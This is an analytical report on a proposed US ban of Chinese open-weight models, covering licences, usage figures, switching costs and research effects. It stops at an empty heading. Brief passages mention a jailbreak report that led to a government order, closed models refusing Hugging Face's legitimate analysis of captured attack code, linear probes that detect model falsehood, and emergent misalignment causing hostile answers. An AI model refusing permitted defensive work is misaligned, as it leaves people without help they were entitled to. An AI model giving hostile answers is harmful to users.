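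Kimi K3 is not especially cheap. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which thezvi describes as only modestly below the prices of Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's Sol. K3 cost more to run than Fable on one word-puzzle test.

Underpricing pays off only if the seller can raise prices later. Alibaba could hardly raise prices on Qwen3, because its licence is irrevocable and lets any host sell the model without paying Alibaba. Moonshot kept more control over K3 by requiring large hosts to negotiate. If it got the 30% share it reportedly sought, a host charging $15 for a million tokens would owe Moonshot $4.50. The committees are right that this changes the commercial terms, and later models may well have similar or stricter licences.

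Lambert thinks Chinese laboratories published their weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from Silicon Valley, and he doubts that the open releases began as a state plan. But he thinks Chinese officials now expect to profit after building up distribution, as China did with cars and solar panels. The result for an American customer could be much the same whichever motive came first.

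### What Beijing could take away

On July 7, 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) says the commerce ministry was reportedly leading the talks and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu had taken part. Trivium thinks Beijing wanted the kind of control Washington has over dangerous American models, a different motive from putting pressure on foreign customers.

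Later that month, President Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI, and Moonshot published K3's weights as promised. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Beijing could still reverse that commitment, and the effect on a firm would depend on how it gets its model.

| What the firm uses | If Beijing ended access | If Washington banned use |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese developer's own API | The service stops | The service stops |
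| Kimi K3 at a large American host | The host could lose its agreement with Moonshot, but its copy would still run | The host must drop the model |
| Qwen3 on the firm's own machines | The model keeps working, without later versions | The firm must stop using it |
| A product built on Qwen3 | The product keeps working, but its next version may need another base | The vendor must replace the base |

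An American ban would therefore do more damage than a Chinese cutoff to a firm with its own copy, and would do it immediately. Nobody can suddenly withdraw Qwen3 from the shop's computers, so a planned withdrawal would not spare the shop a sudden one, which might be harder.

The shop would lose access to later versions of the model, which matters more for some products than for others. A chatbot that answers questions about parcels can look up current orders and policies, so an old model may work well for years. Anysphere, which sells a coding tool, would soon need a new base model because its customers quickly notice when a competitor is better.

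Losing security fixes is a more general problem, because attackers will keep inventing ways to hijack agents after a developer stops improving a model. A firm can retrain its copy or add its own filters, but a small firm may lack the skill. The small firm probably has little formal support to lose, since those who download free weights usually have no service contract with the developer.

The committees' argument is stronger when applied to the whole industry. If cheap Chinese models drive American developers out of the open-weight business, firms could lose access to new Chinese versions and find no good American replacement. But that is mainly a reason to support American open models now. A ban might help American developers by removing competition, but it would also take away the models that customers prefer before anyone knows whether those developers will offer a good alternative.

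### When Washington cut off American models

Users can also lose access to American closed models. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after receiving a US export-control order on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's employees, and that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

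The government had reportedly acted after Amazon shared a report on a jailbreak (RANE, 2026). Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that other public models could do the same. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that about two weeks later, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to certain federal agencies and companies. In all, the models were offline for nearly three weeks.

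A firm that ran Qwen3 on its own machines that month had more secure access to its model than an American firm that had built a product on Fable. But Anthropic's customers could still use its other models, and American companies can challenge their own government in court. Beijing might cut off a model to harm American users, whereas the June order affected them only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. A firm can also download an American open-weight model, which avoids both governments' power over the copy it already has.

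### Would a ban protect American AI companies?

Opponents say a restriction would really serve closed American developers. Those companies have a clear commercial motive to support one. When K3 appeared, developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building website interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Interconnects argues that strong open models greatly reduce the profit margins closed laboratories can hope for, and so the money they can raise and reinvest.

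Just Security accuses Anthropic of wanting to use unproven claims of distillation to remove Chinese models while leaving American open models alone. It calls this an indirect way to eliminate Anthropic's main open-source competitors. Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that did not sign the industry letter against restrictions on open-weight models.

This explanation doesn't fit the public record well for the industry as a whole. OpenAI and Google also make most of their money from closed models, and both signed the letter. Amodei has argued against barring American firms from using Chinese open models, although he wants tighter controls on chips and action against distillation. Companies can, however, take different positions in private.

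Supporters can also reply that a policy may help some companies and still be justified. The House committees want the government to support American open-weight models, which would compete with Claude and GPT as well as with Qwen. If those models were good and cheap enough, closed developers would gain little from a ban on Chinese models. If Washington imposed the ban before such models existed, many customers of Chinese models would have to buy from the closed developers, whether or not those developers had asked for the ban.

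## How many firms use Chinese models, and for what?

Nobody knows how many American customers a ban would affect. A firm can download Qwen without signing a contract, paying or notifying anyone, so neither Alibaba nor the US government has a list of users. Meinhardt and colleagues write that no central source has complete data. The available figures range from 6% to 80%, mostly because they count different things. They suggest that Chinese models lead among open-weight models, that a sizeable minority of American AI startups use them, and that most American firms that pay for AI still buy it from OpenAI or Anthropic.

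### Downloads

The House committees' main statistic is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on the leading open-model library over the preceding year, as Bot Mutiny reports. It probably comes from Hugging Face (2026), which runs that library and published the same figure in March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates it to February 2025 through February 2026 and puts the American share at 36.5%. If that source and those dates are right, the figure was nine months old when the committees used it.

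The 41% figure also covers the whole world, so a student in Shanghai counts as much as a company in Ohio. Hugging Face found that people tend to use models from their own region most, which suggests that the Chinese share among American users is below 41%.

Other researchers have calculated quite different shares from the same website. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted downloads only of recently uploaded models, and only within a year of each model's release. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 language models and left out image generators and the small specialised models that search tools use. Between March 2025 and March 2026, downloads of the Chinese models on their list rose from 97 million to 1.15 billion, which was 62% of all new downloads they recorded.

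| Who counted | Period | Chinese share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% |
| Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% |
| Praas and colleagues | 2025 | Over 45% |
| Lambert and Brand | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% |

Growth over time explains some of the spread, but how each count treats models without a clear nationality probably explains more. Models made by individuals and loose online groups account for about half of all downloads. Models that were neither Chinese nor American had two thirds of downloads in the 17.1% count, where American models had 15.8%, but less than a quarter in the 41% count.

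These download shares don't measure how many firms use a model, because every request for a model's files counts as a download. If the online shop's engineers automatically test every change to their website, and each test downloads a small Qwen model again, twenty changes per working day would generate about 5,000 downloads a year. A bank that downloads Qwen once and copies it to a thousand servers generates only one download.

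Automated requests of this kind mostly involve small models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and models with over 100 billion for only 1%, so Kimi K3, the model that set off this summer's argument in Washington, hardly affects the totals. Qwen's lead comes largely from its small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

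American developers do better among large models. Lambert and Brand compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and time since release. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 fell well short of theirs. Firms that wanted a large open-weight model in early 2026 were willing to consider an American one.

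Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that people had downloaded its models more than 3 billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. That averages over 500 million a month, more than three times what Lambert and Brand counted for Qwen in February. Google's and Meta's figures come from Hugging Face, while Alibaba's may include downloads from other sites or of other kinds of model.

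Derivative models are a somewhat better sign of serious use than downloads, because somebody has to adapt the original. Qwen was the base for 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. According to the AI Wire, most of this year's American releases above 100 billion parameters also build on Chinese models. Unlike the worldwide download counts, this is direct evidence about American developers.

### Tokens and spending

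OpenRouter is a marketplace that lets a developer use models from many companies through one account. It records how many tokens each model processes, so its figures exclude models that are downloaded but never used. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

That percentage leaves out closed models and covers only the ten most-used open models each month. The investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that open-weight models more recently had 69.1% of the tokens that he could assign to either type. If Chinese models kept their January share of that, they would have about half of the total:

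0.727 × 0.691 ≈ 0.50.

The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different months, but it fits Reuters' finding, carried by AsiaOne, that the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were all Chinese.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical firms, though. They include developers worldwide who want to compare models or switch to a cheaper one, while a firm that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* concedes that ChatGPT and Anthropic's own coding and office products would "undoubtedly dwarf" OpenRouter's total. OpenRouter's data also excludes firms that run models on their own machines. Token counts give most weight to the heaviest users, so a few teams running coding agents overnight can outweigh many businesses with chatbots.

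The most popular models also differ between OpenRouter and Hugging Face. DeepSeek and Xiaomi models together processed 58% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January, while Qwen dominates downloads on Hugging Face. Developers seem to use large models through hosting services and download small ones, so an order restricting American hosts would affect partly different users than a limit on downloads.

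*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) uses spending data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses. It reports that 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI in July paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic had 43.5% of businesses as customers, and OpenAI had 39.7%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on either company.

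These figures are the best available corrective to OpenRouter's, because they come from businesses' bills and include the closed developers. But the 6.1% includes firms that use these platforms only for American or European models, and it leaves out some firms that use Chinese ones. A firm that runs Qwen on its own computers pays no platform, one that rents Qwen from a general cloud company may just have a larger cloud bill, and one that buys a product built on Kimi pays the product's vendor. IANS reports that the committees made a similar point about Airbnb and DoorDash, neither of which has paid a Chinese developer, saying that spending can reveal little about how widely firms use the technology.

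### Two figures that people misread

Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* has a much higher figure in its title. AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* repeats the figure and attributes it to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

The 80% figure comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and covers only those who build with open models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, told The Economist in August 2025 that a startup pitching to him with open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. In April 2026 the firm again wrote that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. Casado has estimated that 20% to 30% of startups use open models at all, which implies that 16% to 24% of startups use a Chinese model. These figures are one investor's impression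 of the companies that seek funding from him, not survey results.

The second figure comes from the startups' July 22 letter against restrictions, which Y Combinator, a startup investor, signed with 178 other founders and companies. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter cited a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. That figure covers open-weight models from any country, including gpt-oss and Llama, but readers can easily mistake it for the share using Chinese models because the letter was about a ban on them.

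If 80% of those founders used a Chinese model, the share would be just under 40%, about twice Casado's estimate. *What 375 AI Builders Actually Ship* (Tunguz, 2025) found that 70% of teams used open-source models "in some capacity", again counting models from any country, and applying the same 80% gives 56%. Combining surveys this way is risky because builders who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably keener on open models than most founders are.

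Using a model "in some capacity" may also mean using it very little. A startup that sorts its email with a small Qwen model and does everything else with Claude counts fully in all of these figures. In December 2025, Diana Hu of Y Combinator said that Claude had become the most popular choice in its latest group of startups (Sherry, 2025, *The AI Models That Top Startups Are Suddenly Choosing Over ChatGPT*). Half of founders could still be using an open model for something.

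### What firms use the models for

The companies in the House investigation had to describe their use in more detail than survey respondents do. Besides its customer-support assistant, Airbnb has a fine-tuned Qwen model that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither job requires the best model. The summaries have to be accurate and cheap, and at that volume small differences in price add up quickly.

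Airbnb's public statements don't make clear how much of its AI is Chinese. In October 2025 chief executive Brian Chesky said the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, a remark that the House Republican chairmen investigating Airbnb later cited as a prime cause for concern, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). In November 2026 Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it used only a limited number of Chinese ones. The company may have changed its mix under pressure, or both statements could be true if Qwen does most of the customer support while American models do much more work elsewhere, such as writing code.

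Engineers at DoorDash have tried or at least downloaded models from six or more developers in China, according to IANS. The company told the committees that 25 Chinese model families were in approved use on a "non-trivial" scale, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs for each. At that threshold, all 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000, so the number doesn't necessarily mean deep dependence. DoorDash expected to replace most of them almost immediately, though one could take up to six months. One of its co-founders has said that an internal system sends some tasks to Kimi. Smalley lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses, and the inventory use is probably DoorDash's.

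Anysphere relies on a Chinese model more heavily, because it sells Composer 2, which is built on Kimi. Programmers at other companies use a descendant of Kimi whenever they choose Composer 2 in Cursor, but those companies would not appear as users of a Chinese model in any of the counts above. Heavybit says this approach suits Cursor because it needs a model that can write and edit code quickly and cheaply, but doesn't need one that is also good at biology. Cursor can take a general open model and train it on data from its own users. SpaceX has bought Anysphere, so this is no longer an example of a small company relying on a Chinese model.

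Two legal products are also built on Chinese models. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian information company that owns the Reuters news agency, retrained Qwen into a system called Snowdon and built its Thomson-1 model on that. Thomson-1 replaced Claude, an American model, for document review. Harvey, a startup that sells AI tools to lawyers, trained its Harvey Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and reported that the model beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Harvey had previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI is one of its investors.

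Named examples from smaller firms are scarce. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code, tested open coding models and found that every competitive one came from a Chinese laboratory, according to a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026). This is better evidence of the options such a firm has than of which models it used in its product.

Hugging Face is a clearer example of use, though it is a well-known company and not a tiny one. After AI agents broke into its systems this year, its staff wanted to analyse the attack code they had captured. The leading closed models refused because their safeguards treated the code as dangerous. The team finished the work with a compressed version of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, running on Hugging Face's own machines. Hugging Face needed a capable model that would not refuse, and price played no obvious part in the choice. An American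 open-weight model might have done as well.

The federal regulations website ran an Alibaba model even though the FBI had accused the model's developer of copying Anthropic's technology. The government isn't a firm, but its case is a reason to be cautious about counts that rely on organisations reporting their own use. The government was publicly worried about Chinese models, yet had one on its own website until reporters noticed, so a small company with no compliance staff may well have one without knowing it.

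### Small firms compared with large ones

Large companies are probably more likely than small ones to use a Chinese model somewhere, because they have more engineers and more tasks to try one on. The documented cases fit this, but they are weak evidence because the committees chose large, familiar companies, which they described as "illustrative, not exhaustive", and a ten-person startup that runs Qwen seldom makes the news. In a large company, the Chinese model is also usually one component among many, so Airbnb, for example, could keep renting out rooms without Qwen.

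Small firms vary widely in how they use Chinese models. An AI startup whose only product is a retrained Kimi or Qwen depends on that model far more than DoorDash depends on any of its 25 models. If Casado's estimate and the founders' survey are roughly right, between a sixth and two fifths of American AI startups probably use a Chinese model for something. The share that could not sell their product without one must be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

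A typical small business, such as a dentist or an online shop, is unlikely to download model weights. It is more likely to pay for ChatGPT or for a customer-service product with a model inside. Ramp's 6.1% is probably a better guide to deliberate use among such firms than anything from Y Combinator, though it may still be too high, since Ramp's customers may well be keener on new technology than the average small business. Small firms' use through vendors could be much higher.

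It is fairly certain that Chinese models lead among open-weight models. They are ahead in downloads, derivatives and tokens, and the House committees found a reason in a recent ranking, where the best American open model placed tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The number of American firms using them is a guess. A survey asking a random sample of American businesses which base models they run would help a great deal, although many would first have to ask their software suppliers.

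## What would a ban cost a small firm?

A ten-person firm with moderate AI use would probably pay between $20,000 and $45,000 in the first year to replace a cheap Chinese model. That expense would hurt, but few firms would close because of it. A startup that sells little besides a model's output could lose all its profit, because American open-weight models don't yet match the best cheap Chinese ones on quality and price.

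### What the firm has to replace

The price per token is the easiest cost to see, but switching models also takes engineering work. Most hosts accept requests in a similar format, so an engineer can often connect the online shop's chatbot to a new model in an afternoon. But models respond differently to the same instructions. If Qwen returns only an order number and its replacement puts the number in a sentence, the program that looks up the order may fail. The engineer then has to rewrite the instructions and run old conversations through the new model to find what else has broken.

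A firm that has fine-tuned its model must also fine-tune the replacement. The shop trained Qwen on its support conversations, and it can't simply copy the resulting changes in Qwen's weights into another model. It can reuse the conversations if it kept them. Even after this work, the new model may be worse at the job.

A firm that moves to a closed model also loses some control over its data. Messages that stayed on the shop's own machines would go to OpenAI or another closed developer. A contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but that doesn't reassure everyone. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, complained that closed tools are too expensive and offer too little clarity about intellectual property. The loss of control hardly matters for questions about parcels, but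 a small law firm might have to ask its clients for permission. A firm that already rents Qwen from an American host would lose less, since its messages already go to another company.

### How good are the alternatives?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for a quarter of the score, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. The company rescaled the index in late October 2026, so older scores are not comparable with newer ones. The same version of Beam, the first open-weight model from the American startup Reflection AI, scored 30 on the old scale and 18 on the new one.

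The table shows models' scores on the new scale and their list prices per million tokens. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, collected the scores for Kimi, DeepSeek and Beam on November 26. The prices for Kimi and Mistral, and for the closed models in the example below, come from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026). DeepSeek's price comes from Doets's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), and Glimmer's comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*.

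| Open-weight model | Developer | Score | Input / output price | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 46–47 | $2.00 / $10.00 | Moonshot's own terms for K3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 32–33 | $0.15 / $0.60 off-peak | MIT |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 26 | $0.70 / $2.10 | Open weights |
| Beam 1.0 | Reflection AI, US | 18 | — | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta, US | 6 | $0.30 / $1.20 | Apache 2.0 |

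The MIT licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0, so the American models are at least as permissively licensed as the Chinese ones, but their quality is lower. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs half as much as Muse Glimmer and scores more than five times as high. The House committees seem right in finding that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model "at the price and performance the market demands".

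Two other American model families, Nvidia's Nemotron and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are harder to place because their scores come from an older scale. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) gave Nvidia's model 47.7, fairly close to the 53.9 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, though Moonshot has since released K3 and K3.1 Pro. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reported that Nemotron was also faster than open-weight rivals of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 33.3, but it dates from August 2025.

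American models compare better among those small enough for a firm to run itself. Meta's Glimmer, released in August, has 30 billion parameters and fits on a single AI chip. At its release, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated it only slightly below Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 38 on the scale then in use. A firm running that Qwen model on its own computer pays for the machine and electricity, not for tokens, so switching to Glimmer would barely change its monthly costs. But Glimmer quickly fell behind. By late November its score of 6 was half the median for small open-weight models, and hosts charged more for it than for most of them, according to Artificial Analysis.

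Few small firms will run the larger models on their own hardware. The cloud company Yotta Labs (2026) points out that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash takes up about 510 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. Most small firms rent access to a model instead, and a closed American model is a realistic substitute for them.

At the top of the market, Chinese models have largely lost their price advantage. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that leading Chinese models cost between one-sixth and half as much as comparable closed ones, but Kimi K3.1 Pro now has the same list price as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol also outscores it in all six business fields that Artificial Analysis rates, including finance, law and engineering. A firm that rents Kimi K3.1 Pro could switch to Sol without paying more per token and would probably get better answers. It would lose the option of running the model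 itself, but few small firms could run a model that large.

List prices can also be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others to do the same job. According to Solvimon, K3 reasoned at such length that comparable tasks cost 50% to 70% more than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, despite similar list prices. That comparison does not cover K3.1 Pro. The same text takes about 30% more tokens on recent Claude models than on older ones.

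### Two billion tokens a month

Suppose a ten-person company sells software that reads customers' invoices and answers questions about them. It processes two billion tokens a month, 90% of them input and 10% output. It takes in $150,000 a month and spends $130,000 on everything except the model, leaving $20,000 for the model and profit. These business figures are invented, but the token prices are real.

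The company starts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its monthly bill, with tokens counted in millions, is

1,800 × $0.15 + 200 × $0.60 = $390.

This uses DeepSeek's off-peak price. The peak price is double, but the peak hours Yotta Labs lists fall in the American evening and night, so a firm that works in the daytime would mostly avoid it. An American host would set its own price, which might not be higher. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists an older DeepSeek model at $0.09 and $0.18.

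Suppose an engineer costs $800 a day. Connecting a new model and rewriting the instructions takes five days and testing takes ten, so the one-off cost is $12,000. The company has fine-tuned its current model, and repeating that on another open-weight model adds five days and $2,000 of computing, for a total of $18,000. With a closed model, the company puts examples into its instructions instead of fine-tuning.

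| Model after the ban | Monthly bill | One-off cost | Monthly profit | Profit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (stays with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | $390 | $0 | $19,610 | 13.1% |
| Muse Glimmer (American, open) | $780 | $18,000 | $19,220 | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 4 (French, open) | $1,680 | $18,000 | $18,320 | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (cheap, closed) | $2,800 | $12,000 | $17,200 | 11.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (mid-priced, closed) | $5,600 | $12,000 | $14,400 | 9.6% |
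| GPT-6.2 Astra (frontier, closed) | $22,400 | $12,000 | −$2,400 | −1.6% |

With Glimmer, the bill doubles but rises by only $390 a month. The $18,000 of engineering equals almost four years of that increase, so the price per token matters little to this firm compared with the cost of switching. Over the first year the move costs about $22,700, or a tenth of the company's profit. Glimmer may not be good enough, though. It could probably find the due date on an invoice, but it would be a poor choice for a product that has to reconcile a year of accounts.

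Terra is the safer replacement, but it would make the bill seven times as large. The first year would cost about $40,900 including the engineering, or 17% of profit. Mistral Large 4 falls between the two at about $33,500. It is the best open-weight alternative in the table, but it would be available only if the ban covered Chinese models alone rather than all foreign models.

Terra is probably not the cheapest usable closed model either. Solvimon reports that the price of Anthropic's cheapest tier fell 90% over twelve months. If the fall started from Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 and $5 per million input and output tokens, the new price is around $0.10 and $0.50. The company would then pay under $400 a month, about the same as it pays now, even after allowing for Claude's extra tokens. It would need to test whether such a small model could do the work.

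Using Astra for everything would turn the company's profit into a loss, but hardly any firm would do that. According to Nolan, Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time, made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. If the company sent a tenth of its work to Astra and the rest to Terra, it would pay $4,760 a month and keep a margin of about 10%. DoorDash already splits its coding work between an expensive model and a cheap one. In its tests, Kimi K2.6 combined with Fable 5 performed better and cost less than the all-Anthropic arrangement it had been using, according to ComplexDiscovery. After a ban, DoorDash could keep using Fable for hard tasks but would need a cheap replacement for Kimi.

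### Would hundreds of companies "instantly die"?

Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle and a member of the Little Tech Association, predicted in July that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die" (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*).

The word "instantly" is hard to reconcile with DoorDash's estimate that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost at once. One model, which is embedded in a larger system, might take six months. DoorDash had a reason to sound independent of these models, since the committees were investigating it, but its account fits how often firms change models anyway. Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire its whole K2 series by the end of December 2026 and asks customers to prepare to migrate. Everyone who uses K2 through Moonshot's own service therefore has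 to switch by then, with or without a ban.

A ban would cost a small firm most if its other programs depend on a foreign model's scores or categories, because engineers may have to adjust each of those programs and check the whole system again. Some small firms have built their entire product this way. A model that only drafts replies is easy to replace, because a person can see whether the new drafts are good.

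"Die" depends on how many tokens a firm uses for each dollar it earns. On Terra, the invoice company pays $1,400 per billion tokens, so its $20,000 would be gone at

$20,000 / $1,400 ≈ 14 billion tokens a month.

On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same 14 billion tokens cost about $2,800, and the company is comfortably profitable. A startup whose agents write code all day could use that many tokens. Under a ban, it would have to raise its prices, use fewer tokens or find investors to cover the loss, and some startups would fail. Doshi may be right that hundreds are in this position, but nobody has counted them. Those that failed would more likely run out of money over several months than overnight.

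A small firm has some advantages over DoorDash. It may have only one chatbot, while DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models, and the engineer who chose the model can replace it without asking a purchasing department. If the firm never fine-tuned anything, it may finish the switch in a week.

A ban would be harder on a small firm because it has thin margins and few staff. Twenty days of engineering work would barely affect DoorDash, but it would occupy both engineers at a company that has only two for two weeks. Small firms also generally pay OpenAI's list price, while large customers can negotiate a discount. They are less likely to have a good collection of test cases, so they may learn about the replacement model's mistakes from their customers.

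Firms that sell a retrained Chinese model, as Harvey does with Kimi K3, would have the hardest time switching. They would have to start again from a weaker base model such as Beam, or customise a closed model whose weights they could never hold. A comparison of token prices would not include this loss.

### Who would gain?

Doshi said, "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic." The example partly supports him. When the invoice company moves to Terra, it pays a closed American developer $2,800 a month instead of paying DeepSeek or a host $390. But OpenAI and Google would compete with Anthropic for the same customers, and a firm with simple tasks could stay with an open-weight model.

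American open-weight developers would gain users but not necessarily income, since anyone can run Beam or Glimmer for free. Nvidia might do best, because it earns money from the chips no matter which American model customers choose. The hosts that now rent out Chinese models would keep the customers who moved to Beam or Glimmer and lose many of those who moved to a closed model.

A ban could also raise prices for firms that have never used a Chinese model. In the months after K3 appeared, Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase and launched Opus 5.5 at 20% less than Opus 5. OpenAI set Sol's input price at $2, down from $5 for the previous version. Solvimon attributes these cuts to pressure from open models. The timing fits, though the American companies also compete with each other and their costs have been falling. If a ban removed that pressure and Sol's input price went back to $5,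 the invoice company would pay $9,000 a month for input alone, instead of $3,600.

### What a phase-in or a subsidy would change

A phase-in would remove much of the one-off cost of switching, but not the monthly difference in price. Moonshot releases a new model every one to three months, and a firm that wants to keep up has to test each replacement anyway. With a year's notice, the firm could switch to an American model at its next planned upgrade and pay for little extra engineering.

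A year might also bring better American models. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model than Glimmer, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. Reflection is already training a successor to Beam. FutureSearch gives Reflection only a 5% chance of leading the open-weight ranking before 2028, but the invoice company only needs an American model about as good and as cheap as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is today, which is a much less demanding standard.

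The government could instead pay firms to switch, as it paid telecom carriers to replace Huawei equipment. An $18,000 grant would cover the one-off cost in the example, and grants to a thousand such firms would total $18 million. Covering the higher monthly bill for Terra would add $29 million a year per thousand firms for as long as the price gap lasted, and that money would go to OpenAI.

Funding American open-weight models would help for longer, but building one is expensive. FutureSearch reports that Reflection alone spends roughly $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year, on rented computing. For the same amount, the government could cover the Terra price gap for about 62,000 firms like the invoice company. However, private investors are paying Reflection's bill, and any firm could use a good open-weight model, including firms that process far more than two billion tokens. A ban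 that took effect only once such a model existed would cost small firms much less than a ban with a fixed date.

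## What would a ban do to AI safety research?

A ban on Chinese models would disrupt a good deal of AI safety research unless it exempted researchers. Researchers could run many of their experiments on American or European open-weight models instead, though switching would take time. They would still need the Chinese models to study those models directly, and such studies supply much of the evidence on whether the models are dangerous. Congress could easily write a research exemption, but it would help little if American websites had to delete the model files.

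### Why researchers need weights

Safety researchers study why models misbehave and how to detect or prevent it. Through an API, they can usually see only the text a model produces, but with the weights they can also record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word.

One common way to read activations is a linear probe. A researcher records the activations h, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, while a model gives some answers that the researcher knows are true and some that are false. A program then searches for a list of coefficients w and a constant b that make

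1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

come out near 1 for the false answers and near 0 for the true ones. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its own coefficient and adding up the results. If the probe also works on new answers, the activations contain a sign of falsehood that a reader of the text might miss. Researchers can also alter the activations while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes, which is better evidence of a cause.

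Researchers can sometimes retrain a model without its weights. OpenAI let customers fine-tune some of its closed models, and Betley and colleagues used that service for their emergent misalignment experiment, in which training on insecure code made a model give hostile answers on other subjects. But OpenAI kept the retrained weights, so outsiders could not examine them to see what had changed.

Developers also shut down closed models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing. About a third of those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had used at least one version that its developer had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody can rerun that part of the work through an official service. A scientist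 who keeps a copy of Qwen can rerun old experiments as long as they have a working computer to run it on.

A strict ban would create a similar problem for work on Chinese models. Dong and colleagues found 8,788 papers that use a Qwen model and 3,815 that use one from DeepSeek. An American who wanted to check one of those results might have the right model file but no legal way to run it.

### How much research uses Chinese models?

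There seems to be no count for safety research alone. The best count for science as a whole comes from Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, who searched about 21 million articles and found 157,446 since January 2023 whose authors had used a language model as a research tool or an object of study. In the first half of 2026 there were 45,125 such papers. Qwen was the only model family in 3,544 of them and one of several in 18,011:

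(3,544 + 18,011) / 45,125 ≈ 48%.

Dunivin treats papers that use several model families as a rough proxy for research on AI itself. Most safety work probably belongs in that group, where 62% of papers used Qwen, 26% used DeepSeek and only 5% used Kimi.

These figures are global, and Americans probably rely on Chinese models less. Among 2026 papers that used a single model family and had no visible link to China, Dunivin estimates that 9% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used another open-weight model. The estimate is rough because Dunivin could not establish an author's country for about 60% of the 2026 papers that used only Qwen. The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026) reports that WIRED reviewed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and found more than 60 by US authors that used Qwen. That looks low compared with Dunivin's numbers,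 but the two counts may define use differently.

### Could American models replace them?

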